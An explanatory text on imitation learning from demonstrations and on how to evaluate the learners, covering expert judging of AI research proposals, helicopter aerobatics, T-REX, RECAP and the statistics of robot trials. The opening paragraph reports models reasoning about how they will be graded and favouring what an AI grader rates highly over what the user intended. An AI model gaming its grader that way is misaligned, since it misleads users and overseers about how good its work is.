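The plainest sign of exploitation is a reward that keeps rising while an independent check stays flat or falls. That check has to stay out of training, or the learner will exploit it too. With language models, developers can also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalised metagaming", where a model reasons about how somebody will grade or reward it. This catches only the reasoning that the model writes down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had the impression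 that the next version still put a grader's approval above the user's intent. His *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) calls it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one user's opinion, but training against a model judge would be expected to produce this behaviour.

### Whether judging is easy

A backflip takes about a second and everything that matters about it is visible, which isn't true of many tasks people now want AI to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such task, choosing between proposals for AI safety research, using proposals written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

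To test whether the scores were meaningful, Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of two others who had not taken part in the same discussion. Chance would give 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers working alone therefore agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't help overall. It seemed to help only when the researcher ended up strongly confident. Even that rise, from 59% to 68%, could be random variation, because there were about 70 comparisons on each side.

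The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. These should be among the clearest pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with the label on them 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60%, and the others scored as low as about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so most of the models were indistinguishable from guessing. Those models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest on general tests of AI agents, so general ability did not obviously carry over to this skill.

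Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

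A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the model had a proper chance to judge the proposals. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection has some force, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly. But reward models usually learn from even quicker judgements. Even careful agreement among experts doesn't prove that the proposal they prefer would lead to better research.

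Models do much better at a related task where ideas are judged by their results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best expert's score in less than half the computing time (a 2.3-fold reduction, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In this task, an experimenter who pursues a bad idea finds out within hours. Someone judging a written proposal has to predict how the work would turn out, which is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton warned about, and a learner trained on those predictions never sees the outcome.

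## Going past the expert

A learner that copies an expert perfectly performs as well as the expert, and most copies do somewhat worse. The training loss doesn't measure how an action turns out, so a clone of a slow driver is also slow. The three main ways past this limit are to combine demonstrations that contain different mistakes, to infer what the expert was trying to do and do it better, or to copy first and then practise.

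Combining demonstrations from several experts works like a vote. Suppose five experts choose between two moves, and each independently picks the worse one 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong only about 6% of the time. A policy trained to imitate all five learns roughly how often they make each move, so if it always makes the most common one, it does better than any of them. It still repeats mistakes that most of the experts share.

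### The Stanford helicopter

Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng taught a radio-controlled helicopter aerobatics by combining a pilot's demonstrations and inferring the pilot's goal. According to New Atlas, their early attempts to program flight paths by hand worked for novice-level flips and rolls but failed for complex stunts. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006), they used a pilot's flights to help find a dynamics model and a reward. The helicopter then performed a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel manoeuvre.

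For harder stunts, the pilot repeated each manoeuvre several times. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treated each flight as a distorted version of one intended flight that nobody had observed. Each flight could run faster or slower than the intended one in places, drift gradually out of position, and contain random errors.

Averaging the recordings second by second doesn't work. Three seconds into a flip, the helicopter may be upside down in one recording and already level in another, and the average may be physically impossible to fly. The program instead alternates between two steps:

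1. Stretch or compress each recording in time so that it lines up with the current estimate of the intended flight.
2. Re-estimate the intended flight from the aligned recordings, favouring paths that a rough model of the helicopter says it could fly.

If five recorded flights each miss the intended height by about a metre, and their errors are unrelated, their average misses by about 1/√5 of a metre, or 45 centimetres. Averaging does not remove errors the pilot makes every time, but the researchers could reduce these by adding advice, such as that a good flip stays in one place.

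The aligned flights also improved the dynamics model. The general model's predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to three times the force of gravity in some manoeuvres, largely because it left out the air that the rotor had set in motion. That airflow is hard to measure, but knowing how far the helicopter has got through a particular manoeuvre often makes up for the missing information. Coates and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model for each moment t, and gave data from another moment t′ the weight

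W = exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

They typically set σ to between one and two seconds. When σ is one second, data from one second away count 37% as much as data from the moment itself, and data from two seconds away count 2% as much.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng's *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) gives the whole procedure:

1. Record 20 minutes of varied flying to build the rough model, which then serves for every manoeuvre.
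2. Have the pilot demonstrate the new manoeuvre about ten times, and keep the best five or so.
3. Estimate the intended flight and the more accurate local models.
4. Compute a controller under a reward that penalises departures from the intended flight.
5. Fly the helicopter. If the result isn't good enough, add the new data to the model and recompute the controller.

With this approach, the team could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. It flew continuous flips and rolls, loops, "hurricanes" (fast backward funnels), "tic-tocs" and complete airshows. It also landed by auto-rotation, in which air flowing through the blades drives the rotor. After the pilot had demonstrated only flips, it flew "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre.

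The 2008 abstract reports that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. The 2010 article says more cautiously that it flew as well as the pilot and often better. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary on the work, calls the aerobatics superhuman, but a comparison with one pilot can't support that claim. The helicopter mostly improved on the pilot by carrying out the pilot's own intentions more precisely, so if the pilot had been wrong about what makes a good loop, the helicopter would have reproduced the mistake.

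### Extrapolating from a ranking

Averaging is little use if every demonstration falls well short of what the expert intended. A ranking of the demonstrations can still show what improvement looks like. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns from such a ranking:

1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best.
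2. Take short excerpts from two demonstrations at a time, and train a reward model to give the higher total to the excerpt from the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula supplies the loss.
3. Train a policy by RL on the learned reward.

Suppose three drivers cover 200, 400 and 600 metres in the same time, and the ranking puts the longest drive first. A reward that rises with distance fits this ranking. It would also score a 1,000-metre drive higher than all three, although nobody demonstrated one.

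Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 ranked demonstrations of each game from partly trained agents. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games, and in four of those it more than doubled the demonstration's score. It scored zero in the eighth game, Hero.

Failures like this can happen because the reward model has to score behaviour outside the range of its data. If the drivers who went furthest also followed other cars most closely, a reward for tailgating would fit the ranking as well as a reward for distance, and RL would take the tailgating to an extreme. A ranking also doesn't show where a trend stops being good. Driving at 60 kilometres an hour may be better than driving at 50, and 50 better than 40, but that doesn't mean 150 is better than 60.

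In a 2020 follow-up, Brown and colleagues removed the need for human rankings. They trained a policy to imitate the demonstrator, added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assumed that noisier runs were worse. This assumption is usually safe, but extrapolating beyond the best run remains just as uncertain.

### Running a copied policy faster

A copied policy can also beat its demonstrators on speed, without inferring a goal or practising. People who control a robot remotely tend to move slowly, and the policy inherits their pace. But sending its commands faster makes the arm lag behind its targets, which puts the policy in situations its training data never covered.

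Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, deal with this through four changes:

- The policy learns the positions that the arm reached, instead of the operator's commands, and a more precise controller follows them.
- Each new plan continues smoothly from the last one, unless the arm has strayed too far for the old plan to be a useful guide.
- The robot slows down for delicate moments, such as closing its gripper.
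- The software schedules actions to keep the arm moving while the policy computes the next plan.

The researchers compared SAIL with a policy that they simply sped up, running each method ten times per task on real robots. The table gives the success rate, then the speed of successful runs as a multiple of the demonstrations' speed.

| Task | Simply run faster | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 10%, 1.85 | 40%, 1.76 |
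| Wiping a board | 90%, 2.34 | 70%, 3.26 |
| Baking | 90%, 2.26 | 100%, 2.54 |
| Folding cloth | 10%, 2.08 | 30%, 2.22 |
| Plating fruit | 60%, 1.66 | 80%, 2.67 |
| Packing chicken | 40%, 1.25 | 90%, 2.30 |
| Serving with two arms | 40%, 1.43 | 70%, 2.39 |

In the real-robot tests, only wiping was more than three times as fast, and SAIL succeeded less often on that task than the simpler method. These results don't support the statement, relayed by Nordqvist (2026) in *AI system helps robots perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times faster*, that most tests ran three to four times faster without losing accuracy. The real-robot tests also didn't include the policy at its normal speed, so they don't measure how much the extra speed lowered the success rate. In simulation, where the researchers did make that comparison, SAIL's success rate was at most five percentage points lower on any of five tasks,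 and its speed ranged from 1.2 to 4 times that of the demonstrations.

Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the controller performs poorly during sustained contact, which would explain the wiping result. Learning reached positions may add to the problem, since these don't record how hard the operator pressed. The robot failed with the hand-sanitiser pump because its data lacked the same information.

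### Adding practice to human driving

Faster execution can't teach a policy to handle situations that the demonstrations left out, but practice can. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities and had it practise in simulation at the same time. Their training objective has roughly this form:

expected future reward + λ × log(probability of the human driver's action)

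The first term comes from RL and the second from behavioural cloning, and λ sets the balance between them. The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road, which is far too little to describe good driving on its own. The cloning term supplies much of the rest, such as keeping a normal speed and changing lanes as people do.

Imitation alone did well in easy driving situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult situations, adding RL reduced failures by more than 38%. Recordings of good drivers contain few near-crashes. A simulator can produce as many as the learner needs, but the other cars in it may not behave as real drivers would.

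### How RECAP combines demonstrations, corrections and practice

Practice is harder on real robots, where each attempt takes minutes and can spill coffee. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π\*0.6* (2025) explains that demonstrations can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely make it dependable. The company's answer is a method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train a vision-language-action model as follows:

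1. Gather tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Train a *value function* on them, a network that predicts from the camera images and the instruction how long the robot still needs to succeed.
2. Use the value function to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. Train the policy on all the actions, with the label as an extra input.
3. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, labelling all of them as good.
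4. Let the robot attempt the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake, as in human-gated DAgger.
5. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task, label the new actions, and retrain the policy. Label everything the operator did as good.
6. Return to step 4 if the policy needs more practice.

The value function turns a single mark at the end of an attempt into a judgement of each action. Every step costs one point, a success adds no further cost, and a failure adds a large penalty. The value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining if the attempt is going to succeed, and much lower if it is going to fail. After step 3, the program judges an action by looking 50 steps ahead, which is one second on this robot:

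advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts success in 3,000 steps, or one minute. One second (50 steps) later, it predicts 2,900 more steps. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot is one second ahead of the original prediction. If the robot had crumpled the sleeve and the prediction had risen to 3,400 steps, the advantage would be −450.

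Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, because it gripped it at the wrong angle. A good value function's estimate drops when the robot makes the bad grip, so the grip gets the bad label even though the failure comes later.

The program labels an action as good if its advantage is above a threshold. The earlier version of *π\*0.6* (2025) usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions from practice counted as good. For T-shirts and shorts it lowered this to about 10%, because the policy was already reliable but slow. The label is a line of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds of action and always receives the positive label in use, so it can learn from every attempt without learning to repeat the bad ones.

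### What practice added

The researchers measured success and throughput (successful completions per hour). The practice data included attempts the robot made alone and, for most tasks, attempts with human corrections.

| Task and time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 attempts alone in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
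| Double espresso, 200 s | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking boxes, 600 s | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round, then doubled in the second |

These gains are relative to the policy after step 3, which had learned only from demonstrations. Its pretraining already distinguished better actions from worse ones, so it was more than a plain clone. The 2025 version reports that this policy outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the gain over pure imitation was probably larger than the table shows.

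The final system also made espresso for 13 hours continuously and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs are good evidence of endurance. But in the measured tests, the robots worked in the same setting where they had practised, so the table provides little evidence of how well the improvement would carry over to another kitchen or factory.

On T-shirts and shorts, a policy that also learned from the robot's own attempts, made without human help, did better than one trained only on demonstrations and corrections. An operator can correct an obvious mistake but can't easily show the robot how to save half a second on each movement. The researchers also found it hard to give corrections once the robot was nearly as fast as the people who had collected the data.

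Two standard RL methods did much worse than RECAP on the same laundry data. One, which largely discards the poorer actions, learned a slow policy. The other was stable only with very small updates, and then it hardly improved.

RECAP provides strong evidence that practice improves a policy copied from human operators, but not that the practised policy outperforms those operators. Its main comparisons are between versions of the policy, and it includes no timed contest against the operators.

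### Choosing among the copied policy's own suggestions

RECAP retrains a policy with billions of parameters in each round, which took 200 hours of computing on an H100 chip on average. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, leave the copied policy unchanged and train only a smaller network to judge its suggestions. Their method, Q-Planning, has four steps:

1. Train the judging network on the original demonstrations to estimate how likely a chunk of actions is to lead to success, and how soon.
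2. In use, have the copied policy suggest 32 or 64 chunks. Score each one and carry out their average, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
3. Record whether the attempt succeeded, and add it to the data.
4. Retrain the judging network on the demonstrations and all the attempts so far, then repeat from step 2.

A cloned policy can't usefully imitate a failed attempt, but the judging network can learn to give the actions in one a low score. The table compares the cloned policy with Q-Planning before and after practice. The last column shows a policy that practised by imitating only its own successes. LIBERO-10 and RoboTwin are sets of simulated tasks, and the other two tests used real two-armed robots.

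| Test | Copied policy | Q-Planning before practice | Q-Planning after practice | Imitating successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 90% | 93% | 99% | 93.5% |
| RoboTwin | 83.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% | – |
| Stacking cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

The real robots started from 100 demonstrations and practised for five rounds of 20 attempts. A person had to mark each attempt as a success or failure, although the researchers describe this practice as free of human intervention.

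Averaging the suggestions reached 99% on LIBERO-10, while always choosing the top suggestion levelled off at 95%. One possible reason is that averaging makes the robot less dependent on errors in any single score. On a task with two very different solutions, averaging could easily do worse than choosing the top suggestion, because two good ways round an obstacle can average to a collision. The weights do little to prevent this, since with the researchers' settings the best suggestion can count at most 2.7 times as much as the worst.

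### How practice can undo what the learner copied

Early in practice, the learner's estimates of which actions are good can be badly wrong, and acting on them may destroy skills it already has. Giridhar and colleagues gave several other methods the same amount of practice on LIBERO-10. One collapsed, another swung between 69% and 91%, and a third stayed below the copied policy it had started from. These methods were competitors to the researchers' own, so better tuning might have helped them, but the results show that practice doesn't always improve a good copied policy.

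The systems in this section protect the copied behaviour in different ways. Lu and colleagues keep rewarding the driver for acting like a person. RECAP starts each round of retraining from the original pretrained model to keep errors from building up. Q-Planning leaves the policy unchanged and trains the judging network on batches that are half demonstrations.

A less visible problem arises when the success label doesn't cover something the expert took care over. Suppose a robot can fold a shirt carefully in 120 seconds or roughly in 100, and the person marking the attempts accepts both. At 50 steps a second, the rough fold scores 1,000 points higher under RECAP's reward. Even if the demonstrators always folded carefully, practice will gradually remove the care because it only adds time.

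Another of Amin and colleagues' tests shows the effect of the label. They laid out a T-shirt in a position that often led the policy to fold it wrongly, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can therefore fix a very specific fault, as long as somebody has noticed it and included it in the definition of success. Before practice begins, it is worth asking the demonstrators which of the robot's mistakes would annoy them.

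### What demonstrations still contribute

Q-Planning can choose only among actions that the copied policy suggests, so the judging network can't help if the policy never suggests a chunk that leads towards success. RECAP has a similar limit because it relies on random variation in the policy and on human takeovers to discover new solutions. For both methods, the policy must learn enough from demonstrations to succeed in some attempts.

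AlphaGo Zero shows that learning doesn't always require expert demonstrations, but a robot is very unlikely to make an espresso by moving at random, so it needs demonstrations to start from. Physical Intelligence expects demonstrations to define new behaviours, corrections to refine the strategy, and the robot's own experience to perfect the details. If so, experts will spend less time repeating tasks that the robot can nearly do, and more time demonstrating new ones and deciding what counts as success.

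## Testing whether the apprentice has learned the task

Researchers can grade a learner trained on a written reward by how much of that reward it earns. A learner that copied an expert has no agreed score, and a low training loss shows only that it fits the expert's recorded behavior. Researchers use several substitute measures, but each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it requires | What it can miss |
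|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the expert's actions | Demonstrations kept out of training | Whatever follows from the learner's own mistakes |
| Success in rollouts | A robot or simulator, and a definition of success | How the learner did the task, and rare failures |
| Match with the expert's feature totals | Rollouts and a list of features | Anything not on the list |
| Blind human comparison | Videos of rollouts, and people to judge them | Force and anything else that video doesn't show |
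| A score kept out of training | A score that people trust | Whatever the score leaves out |

Comparing the apprentice's feature totals with the expert's is most informative when some of the features were not used in training. If a car was trained to match the time an expert spends in each lane, matching those times is weak evidence that it has learned to drive like the expert. If it also brakes hard and changes lanes about as often as the expert, without being trained to, it has probably learned more of how the expert drives.

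Human judges should not know which policy they are watching, since they may favour the one they expect to win. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each judge watches a video of a person doing a task and two robots' attempts at it in the same scene, without the models being named. The judge marks each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, rates the imitation from 0 to 10, and picks the better attempt. Scoring success and imitation separately can reveal a robot that finishes the task in a way the demonstrator wouldn't have. But only one person judges each pair, so the results don't directly measure how often judges disagree.

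### How well prediction accuracy forecasts success

Prediction accuracy is the easiest of these measures to obtain, because it needs no robot once the demonstrations are recorded. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested it on 82 of the trained models from the earlier study with 12 to 200 demonstrations. Each model predicted the actions in the 25 demonstrations kept out of training. The *action error* is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions, over the steps the robot would carry out before its next observation. Cowling compared these errors with the results of 930 rollouts on the real arm.

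The table gives rank correlations between error and success. A value of −1 would mean that the model with the lowest error always succeeded most often, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Policy | All models | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Models trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5, whole action part trained | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
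| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts kept | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

In the first column, lower action error goes with higher success, especially for ACT. The second column shows that nearly all of this relationship arises because more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations differs clearly from zero, although a weak relationship would be hard to detect with about ten tests per model.

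Among different kinds of policy trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often (error and success had a correlation of +0.90 across the five versions in the table). Diffusion Policy with the idle starts kept had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of the reason is that predictions get worse further into the future, and the error is calculated over 100 steps for ACT but 24 for Diffusion Policy.

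SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both are scored over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the gap came from rollouts in which the arm never started moving. In rollouts where the arm did move, the success rates were 71% and 73%, and the correlation between error and success across SmolVLA's models was −0.81.

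Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations can't detect whether it will fail to start the arm, because the demonstrator always moved. The pauses at the start of the demonstrations even lower the error of a policy that stays still. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening images of a demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet tested whether this check predicts how often the arm starts.

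The training loss, calculated on held-out demonstrations, is a poor guide even to when training should stop. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, it measures how well the network removes noise that the program has added to the demonstrations. This loss rose to between two and five times its starting value during training, while the error in the actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through. Action error is a better guide to when to stop, and it also helps to identify broken training runs.

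### Measuring error where it matters

Averaging a policy's error over a whole demonstration gives most of the weight to moments that hardly affect the outcome. For example, a robot moving a bottle has to line up its gripper precisely, but it can then carry the bottle along many different paths. A policy that takes a different path from the expert gets a large error even if its path works just as well.

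*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts errors only in the parts of a recording that decide whether the task succeeds. A vision-language model finds these parts by checking each recording for contact with objects, precise alignment and visibly risky movements. The method also combines predictions as the robot would when running, and allows for actions that come slightly early or late.

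Across 27 policies on simulated tasks, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary squared error. The difference was greatest among five policies trained on different amounts of data. The ordinary error ranked them almost exactly backwards (+0.90), and the policy it ranked first succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the best one. The new measure ranked the best policy first in that group and in each of the five others, where policies differed in features such as network size or training length.

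Each group contained only three to six policies, so the correlation within each group is uncertain. The measure also probably can't detect an arm that never starts, because the beginning of a demonstration is rarely one of the critical stretches. It seems a good way to choose which policies to try first on a robot, if someone also checks that they start.

### How many robot trials are enough

Rollouts measure the task directly, but each one on a real robot takes somebody's time. For ACT's 37 successes in 40 with 100 demonstrations, the simplest formula for a 95% interval gives 84% to 101%, which includes an impossible success rate. The Wilson method avoids this. If p is the observed share of successes, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, the interval is

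(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For ACT, this gives about 80% to 97%. For π0.5 with 25 demonstrations, which succeeded 28 times in 40, it gives about 55% to 82%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but comparing the results directly with Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02, which is reasonable evidence that the policies differ. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove that two policies are equally good.

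Smaller differences between policies take far more trials to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 62 trials of each policy if their success rates are 70% and 90%, 200 if they are 80% and 90%, and 690 if they are 85% and 90%. With Cowling's limit of 30 seconds per trial and 20 seconds to reset the objects, the last comparison would take about 19 hours of continuous testing. With ten trials of each policy, the results have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

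These calculations assume that every trial is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will face. Cowling's 40 trials covered only ten arrangements of the balls, and four separately trained models attempted each one. In an extreme case, a robot might always succeed in nine arrangements and always fail in the tenth. Testing each arrangement four times would give 36 successes in 40 and an interval of 77% to 96%. But the last three tests of each arrangement would add no information about new arrangements, so the interval should be based on 9 successes in 10, which gives 60% to 98%.

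The real arm was much less predictable than that. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same arrangements, 40 of 120 outcomes changed, close to the 44 expected if the arrangement made no difference. But the second attempt succeeded in 39 of the 56 cases where the first had succeeded, and in only 23 of the 44 where it had failed, so the arrangements, or differences between the models, probably had some effect. Repeating the same arrangements helps when comparing two policies, because both face the same difficulties. New arrangements are more informative for estimating success in general.

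Pooling several trained models can also hide differences between them. Four SmolVLA models trained with 200 demonstrations differed only in the randomness of their training, but they started the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials each. The average describes the training method, but a robot running just one of these models may perform much better or worse.

Choosing the policy with the best result introduces another error. If ten policies each have a true success rate of 70% and get ten trials each, the best of them will score about 9 out of 10 on average. The reported success rate for that policy should therefore come from a fresh set of trials. The same applies to a score kept out of training, which is no longer independent once somebody uses it to choose between policies.

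Recording more than success or failure makes small tests more useful. Cowling noted whether the arm started, reached the ball, carried it and delivered it, and also measured how abruptly its planned movements changed from one chunk of actions to the next. That measurement distinguished the working version of π0.5 from the failed one at every amount of data, even where ten trials couldn't. Recordings also exposed scoring mistakes. They differed from the operator's notes in 27 of 1,340 trials, and correcting these lowered the success count from 473 to 463.

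### Whether the learner has the goal or only the motions

A robot can repeat a demonstrated movement successfully without having learned what the movement is for. To test whether it has learned this, researchers usually change the starting point, the scene or the objects, preferably one at a time.

Small changes can affect performance even within one task. Models trained on 12 or more demonstrations succeeded 22% of the time on the hardest of Cowling's ten arrangements and 45% on the easiest. The green ball was 60 millimetres from its nearest position in the 12-demonstration set in the hardest arrangement, and 9 millimetres in the easiest. This suggests that the policies relied on familiar positions, but the ball in the hardest arrangement was also partly out of the camera's view. Lighting also made a difference. Five Diffusion Policy models whose training demonstrations kept their idle starts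 moved the arm in 16 of 50 trials in bright light and 2 of 50 in dim light.

In *The Imitator Game*, released in August 2026, Zhou and colleagues studied such changes systematically. A robot receives a video of a person doing a task and has to do the same in its own scene, at one of four levels of difference from the video. They tested nine models in simulation and four of them on a real two-armed robot. The results below come from models trained on paired recordings of people and robots doing up to 45 other tasks, then on ten robot demonstrations of each of the five test tasks. The tea example illustrates the levels, while the percentages come from the real robot doing tasks such as pouring, placing and folding.

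| Level | Change from the video | Example: making tea with a tea bag | XSkill | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The same tea bag in the same place | 53% | 42% |
| L1 | Position | The tea bag lies somewhere else | 57% | 42% |
| L2 | Appearance or shape | Loose tea leaves | 56% | 39% |
| L3 | Type of object | Matcha powder, which has to be mixed in | 29% | 29% |

Performance was stable over the first three levels, but the success rate was only about 40%. The paper calls the L3 result a collapse, which fits XSkill better than the other models. XSkill, which learns skills shared by people and robots, accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in the average from L2 to L3. ACT succeeded in 33% of trials at both levels.

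Failure at L3 also doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the goal. A robot might recognise that it should fill a cup from a tap when the teapot is missing, but be unable to turn the tap. A useful control would test the substitute action separately, then check whether the robot chooses it without help. Each task had only one substitution per level, so another replacement object might give a different result.

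The models did much worse on new tasks when they had no robot demonstrations of them. The best average success rate across all four levels in simulation was 13%, and XSkill reached 29% on the real robot. Ten demonstrations of each task helped a lot. One version of ACT rose from 2% to 84% in simulation, but that version reached 76% from the ten demonstrations alone, without the earlier training on other tasks. Some models gained far more from that earlier training, but most of ACT's ability evidently came from seeing a robot do the task.

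### A 96% success rate in a car factory

A narrower test produced a much higher figure. According to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's models had a 96% success rate in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind introduced the second model in November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model for turning vision and language into action.

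DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials behind the 96% success rate, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the interval would be 80% to 99%, and if they succeeded in 480 of 500, it would be 94% to 97%. The company also didn't disclose the length of the test or the speed of the line. The meaning of the rate also depends on what counted as one success. If 96% was the rate for a single bracket and a container held ten, only about 66% of containers would be filled without a mistake, assuming the errors were independent.

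宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the head of Apptronik, the robot's maker, as saying that a few weeks of further training for this job had improved performance considerably, and that performance dropped little on the real line. This is encouraging, because changes in lighting and equipment often seriously harm performance. But it is evidence of transfer from practice to production on one task, not to a different task.

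The same model's results on other tasks varied widely. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of trials, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The model it replaced had succeeded in 0%, 29% and 0% of trials on the same tasks.

The factory and *The Imitator Game* tested different models, so the gap between 96% and 29% doesn't show that one model is better. Both results are plausible, because a robot can become dependable at a job that barely changes even though robots still fail most of the time when they have to achieve a familiar purpose with an unfamiliar object. A factory that can keep its bins and brackets unchanged may need only a robot that repeats one job dependably, but a household robot must also handle unfamiliar objects.

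### Finding the cause of a failure

A success rate doesn't explain why some attempts failed. The table lists common symptoms and a test that can confirm the likely cause of each. The tests work best when the tester changes only one thing.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls at the start or after a pause | The demonstrations contain idle stretches, so the policy has learned to stay still | Cut the idle stretches, retrain, and compare how often the robot starts |
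| Starts well, then drifts | Compounding error, because the demonstrations contain few recoveries | Start some trials slightly off the usual path and see whether the robot returns to it, then add corrections from such situations and repeat |
| Succeeds only in familiar scenes | The policy has learned fixed motions, or relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right action | Move the object, then restore it and change the background, then the object's shape, and see which change causes the failures |
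| Scores well but looks wrong | The score leaves out something people care about, or the learner exploits errors in a reward model | Have people compare its rollouts blind with the expert's, and check a measurement that played no part in training |
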